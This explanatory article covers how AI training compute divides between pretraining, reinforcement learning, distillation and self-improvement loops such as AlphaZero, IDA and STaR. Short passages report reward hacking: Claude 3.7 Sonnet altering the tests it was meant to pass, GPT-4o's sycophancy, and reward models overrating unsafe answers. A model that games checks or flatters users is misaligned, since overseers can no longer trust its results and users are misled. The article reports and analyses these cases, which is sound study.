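# How AI training compute divides between pretraining, reinforcement learning and self-improvement

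## What is being compared when people ask where training compute goes?

A large language model is a program that produces text, code and other output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. AI companies train models in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and other data, which produces the base model. Post-training is all the training that follows. For models that reason at length before answering, the part of post-training that uses the most compute is usually reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

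Both stages use computing power, or compute, and the balance between them has shifted. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling, when much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining compute. RL on reasoning tasks started late and used little compute at first. In a January 2025 essay, later quoted by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on its RL stage, and that all of them were hurrying to raise the sum to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. It is hard to tell from the published figures how far they have got, partly because people calculate RL's share from different totals.

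### From raw text to a released model

The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so anyone can follow the whole training sequence. The larger of the two sizes has 32 billion parameters. This is small compared with the leading commercial models, whose makers disclose much less.

Pretraining came first and took longest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, which took about nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. At each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable.

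Researchers count this work in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple rule gives the total for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly four operations more, hence the six. For Olmo 3 the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

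The next stage was mid-training, a shorter run on selected material. The Olmo developers did two of these runs in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens, and merged the resulting weights. They then trained on another 100 billion tokens rich in long documents so that the model could handle longer inputs. Mid-training has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) defines it as a stage whose compute and data needs lie between those of pretraining and post-training, while *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase that comes after pretraining and before post-training. The Olmo mix included instruction examples and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues count all of this as part of building the base model, but a developer who counted it as post-training would report a different split for the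 same work.

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good answers. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fine-tuning in 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while the 2024 model Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by other language models such as GPT-4o. So a training stage can rely on AI output even when it involves no RL.

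Preference training follows, using pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then use RL to raise the main model's predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The Olmo team used direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without RL and needs less compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which gives accounts for the whole Olmo family, reports that this step took 661 chip-hours for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, against more than a million for pretraining.

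The next stage is RL on tasks. The Olmo developers mostly used RL with verifiable rewards, in which a known answer or a software test decides the score. Their rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, averaged more than 10,000 tokens. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) notes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning usually approximate a fixed, external dataset, whereas in RL the model learns from its own generations. The model therefore has to write its training material before it can learn from it, and this accounts for much of the compute RL uses.

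Many developers now add a last step, distillation, which trains a model to directly give answers that came from another model or from a process that used more compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with its own fine-tuning and RL. A single student model then generates its own answers and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to those of the specialists. Lambert counts more than ten specialists behind DeepSeek-V4 and nine behind Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese developer. With this method, much of the RL compute goes into models that the company may never release, and anyone adding up the released model's training compute has to decide whether to include it.

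### Two meanings of recursive self-improvement

Because RL and much fine-tuning use text that models wrote, people often discuss them as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI over successive generations. The phrase has two meanings with quite different consequences for compute.

In the narrow sense of self-improvement, a model trains on data that it or its predecessors generated and that some check has filtered or scored. Both RL with verifiable rewards and fine-tuning on a model's own best answers fit this definition. The compute goes into generating attempts, checking them and updating the weights, so if this kind of self-improvement becomes dominant, post-training and data generation should grow relative to pretraining.

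In the wide sense of self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They might write the training code, propose experiments and interpret the results. This doesn't imply that the successor learns mainly by RL, since an automated researcher could just as well discover a better way to pretrain, and the company might then pretrain more. The compute for experiments and for running the AI researchers grows first. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection for a leading company that automates its research, allocates 35% of compute to experiments, 20% to generating synthetic training data and only 5 to 10% to running the AI systems that do the research. Training runs and serving outside customers each get a smaller share than experiments. The forecast may prove badly wrong, but it shows how a company could rely heavily on self-improvement in the wide sense while the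 split inside each training run stayed the same. Whether self-improvement will take most of the compute therefore needs a separate answer for each sense.

### Three totals to divide by

Someone who says that RL takes half the compute has stated a fraction and left out the denominator. There are three in common use.

The narrowest total is the compute for one model's final training run. Epoch AI uses this to mean the run that produced the version a company released, excluding the experimental runs that prepared for it. R&D compute is a wider total that covers all the compute a company uses to develop models, including experiments at many scales, data generation, failed runs and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs at between about a tenth and a quarter of this spending at the three companies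 it examined. The widest total also includes the compute used to serve customers.

A hypothetical company uses 100 million chip-hours in a year, half to serve customers and half for R&D. The final run of its flagship model takes 10 million of the R&D hours, with 6 million for pretraining and 4 million for RL (leaving aside the small stages). Of the other 40 million R&D hours, 20 million go to RL experiments.

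| Denominator | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of the flagship's RL run (4 million) | Share of all RL work (24 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flagship's final training run | 10 | 40% | does not apply |
| R&D compute | 50 | 8% | 48% |
| All compute, serving included | 100 | 4% | 24% |

The same RL run is 40% of the flagship's training compute and 4% of the compute the company uses. The last column shows a second source of confusion, which is that the numerator can change along with the denominator. Moving from the final run to R&D compute lowers the RL share if the numerator is still only the flagship's RL run, but in this example raises it if the numerator also includes the experiments.

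Morrison and colleagues' chip-hour figures for Olmo 3 put RL at about 8% of the final run of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, rising to 17% across the development of the whole family, leaving out offline data generation. RL needed a great deal of trial and error, with development taking over 90% of all RL chip-hours, compared with 68.5% for pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, states that post-training now takes most of a frontier lab's compute. He relies on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that divides all post-training and RL compute at OpenAI and Anthropic by all of their compute, including serving. That fraction is not directly comparable to the 8% for a single Olmo model's final run.

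Even the final training run can be counted in more than one way, because several releases can share a base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. Suppose the invented company did the same and gave three successive models 4 million chip-hours of RL each on top of one pretraining run of 6 million. If each model's total includes all the pretraining, RL is 40% of every final run. If the three models are added together and the pretraining is counted once, RL is 12 million of 18 million chip-hours, or two-thirds. Denain and Wu count a shared base model once, which is sensible for adding up a company's compute. Including all the pretraining seems better for describing what went into one model.

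### FLOP, chip-hours and dollars

The unit matters too. A chip rarely reaches its peak speed, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a workload achieves. Denain and Wu convert between units with this formula:

cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives chip-hours, and the price converts those to dollars. If RL runs at lower utilisation than pretraining, each FLOP of RL takes more chip time and costs more. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining. For RL they assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, which indicates how poorly outsiders know the figure. RL takes 40% of the invented flagship's chip-hours. If utilisation is 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, that is 21% of the flagship's FLOP. If RL utilisation is 3% instead, it is about 7%.

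The gap is even wider for Olmo 3. By the six-FLOP rule, updating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's weights on 18.7 billion tokens during RL took about a third of one percent of its pretraining FLOP. Generating rollouts takes roughly a third as many FLOP per token, so even if the model generated twice as many tokens as it trained on, the RL total would stay below 1%. Yet the same RL used 8% of the chip-hours and about 6% of the electricity, partly because the chips that updated the weights were idle roughly three-quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts.

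Chip-hours are also an imperfect unit because chips differ. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million chip-hours on older AMD hardware to generate synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues leave those hours out when they calculate RL's 17% share, and warn that an AMD hour and an Nvidia hour are not directly comparable in computing capability. Dollars avoid this problem but depend on what each buyer paid. FLOP is the best unit for measuring how much arithmetic went into a model, while chip-hours or dollars come closer to measuring what a company gave up to do RL.

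### Two expectations about the split

A disagreement about what post-training does underlies the accounting. One view is that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and most of its abilities, and the later stages bring them out and shape how the model behaves. In line with this view, Ettinger and colleagues describe a base model whose capabilities for reasoning and tool use can be "easily elicited during post-training". People who hold this view expect diminishing gains from further RL, and they expect pretraining to keep or regain most of the training budget.

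In the rival view, pretraining is a starting point that makes the model competent enough to attempt real tasks. After that, the model would learn mainly from experience, and most of the compute would go to longer tasks and more attempts. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2025, predicted that spending on RL would exceed the billions already going into pretraining.

We cannot decide between these views from compute shares alone, because a share measures how much compute a stage used, and a stage that uses little can still add a lot. RL raised the Olmo 3 models' scores by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning, compared with the preference-trained versions. An advocate of the thin-layer view can argue that so little compute must have drawn on abilities already present. An advocate of learning from experience can reply that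 a stage with such large gains is the obvious place to use more compute.

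## How does reinforcement learning turn compute into capability, and why does it cost so much?

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute mainly because the model has to write out every attempt token by token, and a long attempt may yield only a pass or a fail.

### One training step

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters, describes the procedure in detail. The company trained the model with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1.

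The software picks a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer, and the model generates 16 rollouts. If between 5% and 80% of them pass, the model goes on to generate a full group of 128. Otherwise the software drops the task. After grading the full group, it keeps the group for training only if 10% to 80% of the rollouts passed.

GRPO then compares each rollout with the rest of its group:

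advantage = (rollout's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and 32 of the 128 rollouts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If only 13 pass, the advantage of a pass rises to about +3, so rare successes have a stronger effect. If all of them pass or all of them fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group then provides no training signal, which is why the software filters tasks by pass rate.

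The last part of the step is the weight update, which maximises this quantity:

objective = average over all tokens of min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

A is the advantage of the token's rollout. The ratio r is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it, and clip(r) keeps that ratio within a band around 1. Training makes the tokens of good rollouts more likely and those of bad rollouts less likely, but pushing a token's ratio past the edge of the band brings no further gain. Without such a limit, one batch could change the model so much that its earlier rollouts no longer reflected its behaviour. Microsoft AI made five such updates before copying the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and its RL runs lasted thousands of steps.

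An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO instead uses the average reward from a group of rollouts of the same task. This saves memory, but a reliable average needs many rollouts. SemiAnalysis expected the leading companies to keep using their own variants of PPO because they are less constrained by compute.

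Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the model makes a mistake and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake too. SemiAnalysis suggests this is why OpenAI's o3 made things up so often.

The model also has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, there is an 85% chance that all 16 initial rollouts fail and the software moves on. Training on easier problems may later raise that success rate to 10 or 20%, making the problem useful. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes RL as a way of generating synthetic data, in which a developer uses compute and a verifier to find good examples and then trains the model to predict them. On this description, RL needs a base model good enough to produce a few good examples. Microsoft AI's base model had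 seen no reasoning traces when RL began, and the finished model scored 97% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition.

### Why it matters where the score comes from

RLHF scores answers with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences but only approximates them, and is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. Early in training, the main model usually raises its score by writing better answers. If training goes on too long, the remaining gains come from answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Developers therefore penalise drift from the starting model and stop early, which limits how much compute they can usefully put into RLHF.

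These failures occur in practice. SemiAnalysis attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy, its habit of flattering and agreeing with users, partly to RL on user preference data. When Microsoft AI audited its rollouts, it found that 88% of the responses that broke its safety policy still received a reward-model score of 3 or more. Averaging the reward model's score with the safety judge's could therefore leave a harmful answer with a positive reward, so the company gave any response that failed the safety check the lowest possible score.

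A check against a known answer doesn't become less reliable in the same way as the model moves away from its starting point, so training can continue for as long as there are problems of suitable difficulty. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety. The science and mathematics run, in which every task had a verifiable answer, was the longest. This fits the argument, although a developer might also train for longer on mathematics because it has more mathematics problems.

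Verifiable rewards have their own weaknesses. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes altered the software tests it was meant to pass. A model can also guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so Microsoft AI rewrote most of its multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. Answer keys can be wrong too. To rate difficulty, Microsoft AI had models of four different strengths attempt every problem several times. Where the strongest model rarely agreed with the official answer, an AI judge compared the model's answer with the official one without knowing which was which.

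SemiAnalysis concludes that RL can be efficient in data while being very inefficient in compute. Alibaba's Qwen-3 needed fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for one stage of RL, but SemiAnalysis says selecting such pairs takes extensive filtering and repeated generation by models. This work uses compute before the RL run begins.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real model. A model has 100 billion active parameters, and its developer pretrains it on 15 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule:

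pretraining = 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer then runs RL on a million tasks, with 64 rollouts per task and 20,000 tokens per rollout, which makes 1.28 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so:

RL = 8 × 10¹¹ × 1.28 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

RL therefore accounts for 10% of the model's training FLOP. If the chips run at 30% utilisation during pretraining and 10% during RL, each RL FLOP takes three times as long, and RL takes about 25% of the chip time.

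Now suppose the developer moves to harder tasks that need longer rollouts and changes nothing else.

| Tokens per rollout | RL compute (FLOP) | RL share of FLOP | RL share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 10% | 25% |
| 59,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 50% |
| 176,000 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 85% | 94% |

RL uses more chip time than pretraining once rollouts exceed about 59,000 tokens, and more FLOP once they exceed about 176,000. Doubling the number of tasks or the number of rollouts per task has the same effect as doubling rollout length, because RL compute depends on the product of the three.

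The share of chip time depends heavily on utilisation. The main text of Denain and Wu gives ranges of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL. With those ranges, the original 20,000-token run could take between 8% and 44% of the chip time. The low end is improbable because RL would have to run more efficiently than pretraining.

Rollouts can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and the May 2025 version about 23,000. Microsoft AI initially capped its rollouts at 8,000 tokens, then doubled the cap repeatedly until it reached 128,000. For most of the run, it also penalised long answers, more heavily on easy problems. *Forge V2.0* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes RL for its M4 model with a context window of a million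 tokens, on clusters of 10,000 chips.

Tasks in which the model uses tools take much longer than questions it can answer in a single turn, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result. In his November 2026 talk, Lambert showed a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics or science, 51 minutes and 89 turns for web research, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. He thinks tasks of this length probably use millions of tokens per rollout, which would put them at or beyond the bottom row of the table.

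That comparison probably overstates the compute required. Many of the tokens in a long coding session are files and test results that the model reads rather than generates, and the minutes include time spent waiting for programs to finish. The model also needs all the earlier text at each turn, but the chips can store and reuse their previous calculations. Microsoft AI reports that 97 to 98% of such lookups succeed.

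A developer can also cut the number of tasks. A budget of 1.28 trillion tokens covers a million tasks at 20,000 tokens per rollout, but only 20,000 tasks at a million tokens per rollout. Longer tasks therefore require either a larger RL budget or a narrower range of experience.

### Why RL uses chips so poorly

During pretraining, the whole text is available in advance, so a chip can process thousands of positions at once. When a model generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next. For every new token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does only a little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate. Generating many rollouts in parallel helps, because one reading of the weights serves all of them. But each rollout also needs memory to store calculations from its earlier tokens, and long rollouts fill that memory. Microsoft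 AI names this as the main bottleneck for tasks with a single long answer.

In its largest RL job, the company assigned 4,096 chips to generating rollouts and 768 to updating the weights. Generation took 84% of the chips, although it accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic in the worked example. If the software trained on every token the model generated, each updating chip did about 16 times as much arithmetic as each generating chip. If the software discarded half of the tokens, the ratio was still about eight to one.

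This allows a rough check on the assumed utilisation. Microsoft AI reached about 20% in pretraining. If its updating chips matched that during RL, the whole job ran at only 4 or 5%, at or just below the bottom of the 5 to 20% range. With 20% for pretraining and 4% for RL, the worked example's RL run would take more than a third of the chip time instead of a quarter. The estimate is crude, since the updating chips may have been more or less busy, but it suggests that the 10% assumed for RL is somewhat high.

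Rollouts also finish at different times, and the updating chips sit idle if they wait for the slowest one, as happened with Olmo 3. Microsoft AI ran the two groups of chips asynchronously, so updates continued while long rollouts were still running, but the weights had changed by the time those rollouts arrived. The company discarded any rollout more than eight weight transfers out of date, and at the longest lengths it also lowered the learning rate to make each update smaller. The longest rollouts, which usually came from the hardest problems, were the most affected.

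Grading rollouts also takes compute. A unit test takes almost none compared with the rollout it checks, but many tasks have no such test, and Lambert says that modern environments rely heavily on language models to grade those tasks. Suppose that in the worked example a grader as large as the model reads each 20,000-token rollout and writes 5,000 tokens of assessment. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this adds about 31% to the compute used for RL. A smaller grader would use less compute but might be easier to fool.

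Some companies also have a model monitor the reasoning in the rollouts for signs of misbehaviour. According to Lambert, OpenAI put the overhead at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. In the worked example, this would add only about 5% to RL's FLOP, because generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. The percentage increase in chip time would be several times larger if generation occupies most of the chips.

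### How much a model can learn from one score

Better software might raise utilisation. But Ord argues that even on perfectly efficient chips, an attempt of thousands or millions of tokens would yield only a single score, which contains very little information.

Ord measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so learning the next token in a text gives it at most about 16 bits. Much of the text is predictable, and Ord estimates that the model learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which would let it store about 3 bits per token.

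The information in a pass-or-fail result depends on the pass rate p:

bits per rollout = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result provides the most information on average, 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10% it provides about 0.5 bits, and at 1% less than 0.1, because the model was almost certain to fail. Since the maximum is 1 bit, a rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens at most 0.000001.

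In the worked example, pretraining provides about 45 trillion bits (5.6 terabytes) of information, while the 64 million rollouts provide at most 64 million bits (8 megabytes). Per FLOP, pretraining provides about 80,000 times as much information. With million-token rollouts, the ratio would be about 4 million, though Ord's estimate for tasks of that length is on the order of a million.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. They also don't determine how quickly test scores rise with RL compute, which he has estimated separately. RL clearly works on mathematics and coding, and his best guess is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. Pretraining covers every subject people have written about, so higher benchmark scores used to come with improvements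 in untested areas. Ord expects less of this from RL, which may make a model excellent at the tasks it was trained on but improve it little elsewhere.

Microsoft AI's results provide some evidence on this. Its software training used only a command line and a text-replacement tool, with no environments aimed at the kind of terminal work in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. The model scored 46% on Terminal-Bench, which the company credits to generalisation from its broader training. It trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark much closer to its training tasks, and by 29 points on Terminal-Bench. The skill transferred to some degree, and the much wider gap on Terminal-Bench is what one would expect from Ord's hypothesis. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

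One reply to the argument is that graders can give more than a pass or a fail. A rubric can award partial credit, and SemiAnalysis mentions reward signals that treat individual tokens differently, so that training penalises bad reasoning even when the answer is right. Ord agrees that richer scores could help, but doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from each one. At 5 bits per rollout, pretraining in the worked example would still supply 16,000 times as much information per FLOP as RL. Even with a separate pass or fail for each of the 249 turns of a software task, RL would supply far less information per FLOP than pretraining if the rollout ran to a million tokens.

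Distillation looks more promising. A student model that learns from a teacher's rollouts has a target for every token, as in pretraining, so it can learn much faster than the teacher did. Microsoft AI transferred the results of an RL run into a fresh copy of the base model, and about a million rollouts were enough to match the teacher's performance. In the worked example, training on a million rollouts of 20,000 tokens would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1% of the compute used by the RL run that produced them.

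This also means that a developer can improve its base model without repeating all the RL. The practice is now common. Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, reports that GLM-5, another 2026 model, went through separate RL stages for reasoning, tool use and general behaviour, with distillation across them. But distillation only passes on what a model has already learned, so the first teacher to acquire a skill still has to learn it from sparse scores or from people.

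The reply that seems strongest to me is not available to a bit-counter at all: bits differ in value.

Ord acknowledges that a bit of information from RL is more useful than a bit from pretraining. Much of the information in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas the result of an RL attempt always bears on the task the developer wants the model to do. Nobody has a good way to measure how much more useful an RL bit is, so the ratio of 80,000 can't be converted into a ratio of usefulness.

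Inefficient training can also be worthwhile if the model is used enough. Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company can spread the cost of teaching a model over billions of sessions, which is impossible with a human worker. In the worked example, a session in which the model generates 20,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The whole RL run adds about a quarter to the compute per session if spread over a billion such sessions, and less than 3% if spread over ten billion.

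## How do amplification and self-improvement loops work, and where does their compute get counted?

A model can often give a better answer if it uses more computation than one quick response takes, a technique called amplification. For example, a Go program can search through possible continuations before it moves, and a language model can attempt a problem fifty times and submit an attempt that passes a test. Distillation then trains the model to give the better answer directly. Repeating both steps with the improved model creates a self-improvement loop.

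RL with verifiable rewards loosely fits this pattern, since the model samples a group of attempts and training reinforces the better ones. Some loops use far more amplification, and almost all their compute goes into making the training data.

### Self-play in board games

In 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its single neural network in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of who will win, v.

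Before each move, the program amplifies the network with a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves through the tree of continuations until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the result updates the average value of every move on the path. Later simulations favour moves with high averages. The program then turns the number of visits to each move into new probabilities, π, which usually pick much stronger moves than p.

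The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules of Go determine the winner, z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the predicted winner towards the actual one, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those the search found. The third keeps the weights small. The next search starts from the improved network, so it finds even better moves.

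The first version of AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it won a match against that program 100–0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

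A second version, with a larger network and 40 days of training, shows how much each half of the loop contributes. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network alone chose its most probable move. On this scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, so the 2,130 points added by search are a large gain. But distillation had also made the network strong on its own. With one network evaluation per move, it nearly matched the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program that used search to beat the European champion.

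*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's AI chips, to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. The two kinds of chip differ, so these counts show only roughly how the arithmetic was divided between generating games and training.

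Counting network evaluations gives a better estimate. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go with 800 simulations per move. If a game lasts about 150 moves, that makes around 2.5 trillion evaluations. Training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions in total. Training on a position takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, so generating the games took nearly 300 times as much arithmetic as learning from them.

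The same calculation works for any loop in which one model both generates and learns:

generation's share of FLOP = a ÷ (a + 3k)

Here a is the number of evaluations used to produce each training example, and k is the number of times the model trains on that example. For a language model, a is the number of tokens it generates for every token the developer keeps. The rows below are illustrative, except for AlphaZero's.

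| Loop | a | k | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero learning Go | 800 | 0.9 | over 99% |
| RL that trains once on every rollout | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Keep one attempt in ten and train on it once | 10 | 1 | 77% |
| Keep one attempt in ten and train on it three times | 10 | 3 | 53% |

Better methods can greatly reduce the total compute. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) estimates that DeepMind's main Go run used about 41 TPU-years and Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, used 74 GPU-years. His program, KataGo, surpassed ELF after 1.4 GPU-years. Some of the savings came from easing the shortage of information that Ord describes in RL, which arises in Go because a whole game yields only one win or loss. KataGo ran a full search on a quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest, so it finished more games for the same compute. It also learned to predict which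 player would own each point at the end of the game, so after a loss the training signal could identify which region it had misjudged.

Errors could compound in such a loop if a weaker network started producing the training games. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only after it won 55% of its games against the current best. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network, yet it won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, so the test was evidently unnecessary, at least in that setting. AlphaZero still used the rules to score every finished game exactly.

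In Go, two players making random moves will still finish a game, and one of them will win, so the loop gets a signal from the start. Most language tasks don't provide this early signal. For example, a language model with random weights would practically never write a working program. This is why AlphaZero could do without human data while language models still begin with pretraining. Self-play also produced narrow skill. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

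### Amplification without a final score

A proposed transit system is harder to score than a game of Go. A city could wait ten years and measure the results, but that is far too slow for training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a loop for such tasks called iterated amplification, also known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). The training signal comes from a person who breaks hard questions into easier ones.

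The amplified system consists of a person, H, and several copies of the model, X. Asked to compare two transit designs, H might ask one copy about construction costs and another about which neighbourhoods each design serves, then weigh the answers. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the software records how H chose the subquestions and combined the answers.
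2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate those choices.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions without the person.
4. X trains on those answers and learns to give them directly.

At the start X answers at random, so the only useful answers are the ones H can work out alone. X learns those first. H can then rely on X for simple subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. The amplified system stays a little ahead of X as long as several copies of X working together do better than one. Even a 10% improvement from ten copies would give X something to learn.

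*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, notes that it resembles AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration, the general name for training a network on the results of its own search. The big difference is that Christiano's loop has no outside score like the one that Go's rules provide to correct the search. The quality of an answer therefore depends entirely on how the person splits the question and judges the parts.

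Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. That question can be split into two, each covering half as many repetitions. A hand-written program took the person's place in splitting the questions. The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than with ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

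The loop took about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. Producing an answer meant calling X and H′ 3 to 10 times each, which took about as long as all the training on that answer. X trained on each answer about ten times. If it had trained only once, producing the answers would have taken roughly ten times as long as learning from them, and the loop would have used about eleven times as much computation as supervised learning. The factor of two is therefore a poor guide to how much computation IDA would need for a large language model.

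Errors can compound in this loop because hard answers depend on easier ones. If an answer needs three subanswers and each is right 95% of the time, all three are right only 86% of the time. The experiments had some protection against this because the program returned a question mark when subanswers conflicted, the tasks got harder only once X reached 85% accuracy, and the most basic questions always received correct answers. A person assessing a transit plan couldn't count on correct answers to the basic questions. The experiments also used a hand-written program to split up questions, so they didn't test whether people can do this well for a question like the transit plan.

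Christiano's proposal was meant to make AI safer, but developers might not use it if it needed far more resources than the alternative. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could carry out each proposal without losing that lead. He expected this to be feasible with amplification by imitation for mainly intellectual work, such as general decision-making, but less so for fine motor control. Adding an RL reward might speed up learning, but the developer would then have to run the environments as well.

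Hubinger had similar doubts about ordinary RL, which he thought could take much more compute in complex environments than language modelling does. He also recognized that the comparison wouldn't matter if RL turned out to be necessary for powerful systems.

### The loop in language models

*STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, applied expert iteration to written reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question, and the software keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. When an attempt fails, the software gives the model the correct answer as a hint, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The developers fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning kept, then use the new model to write the next batch. Restarting from the original weights each round limits overfitting.

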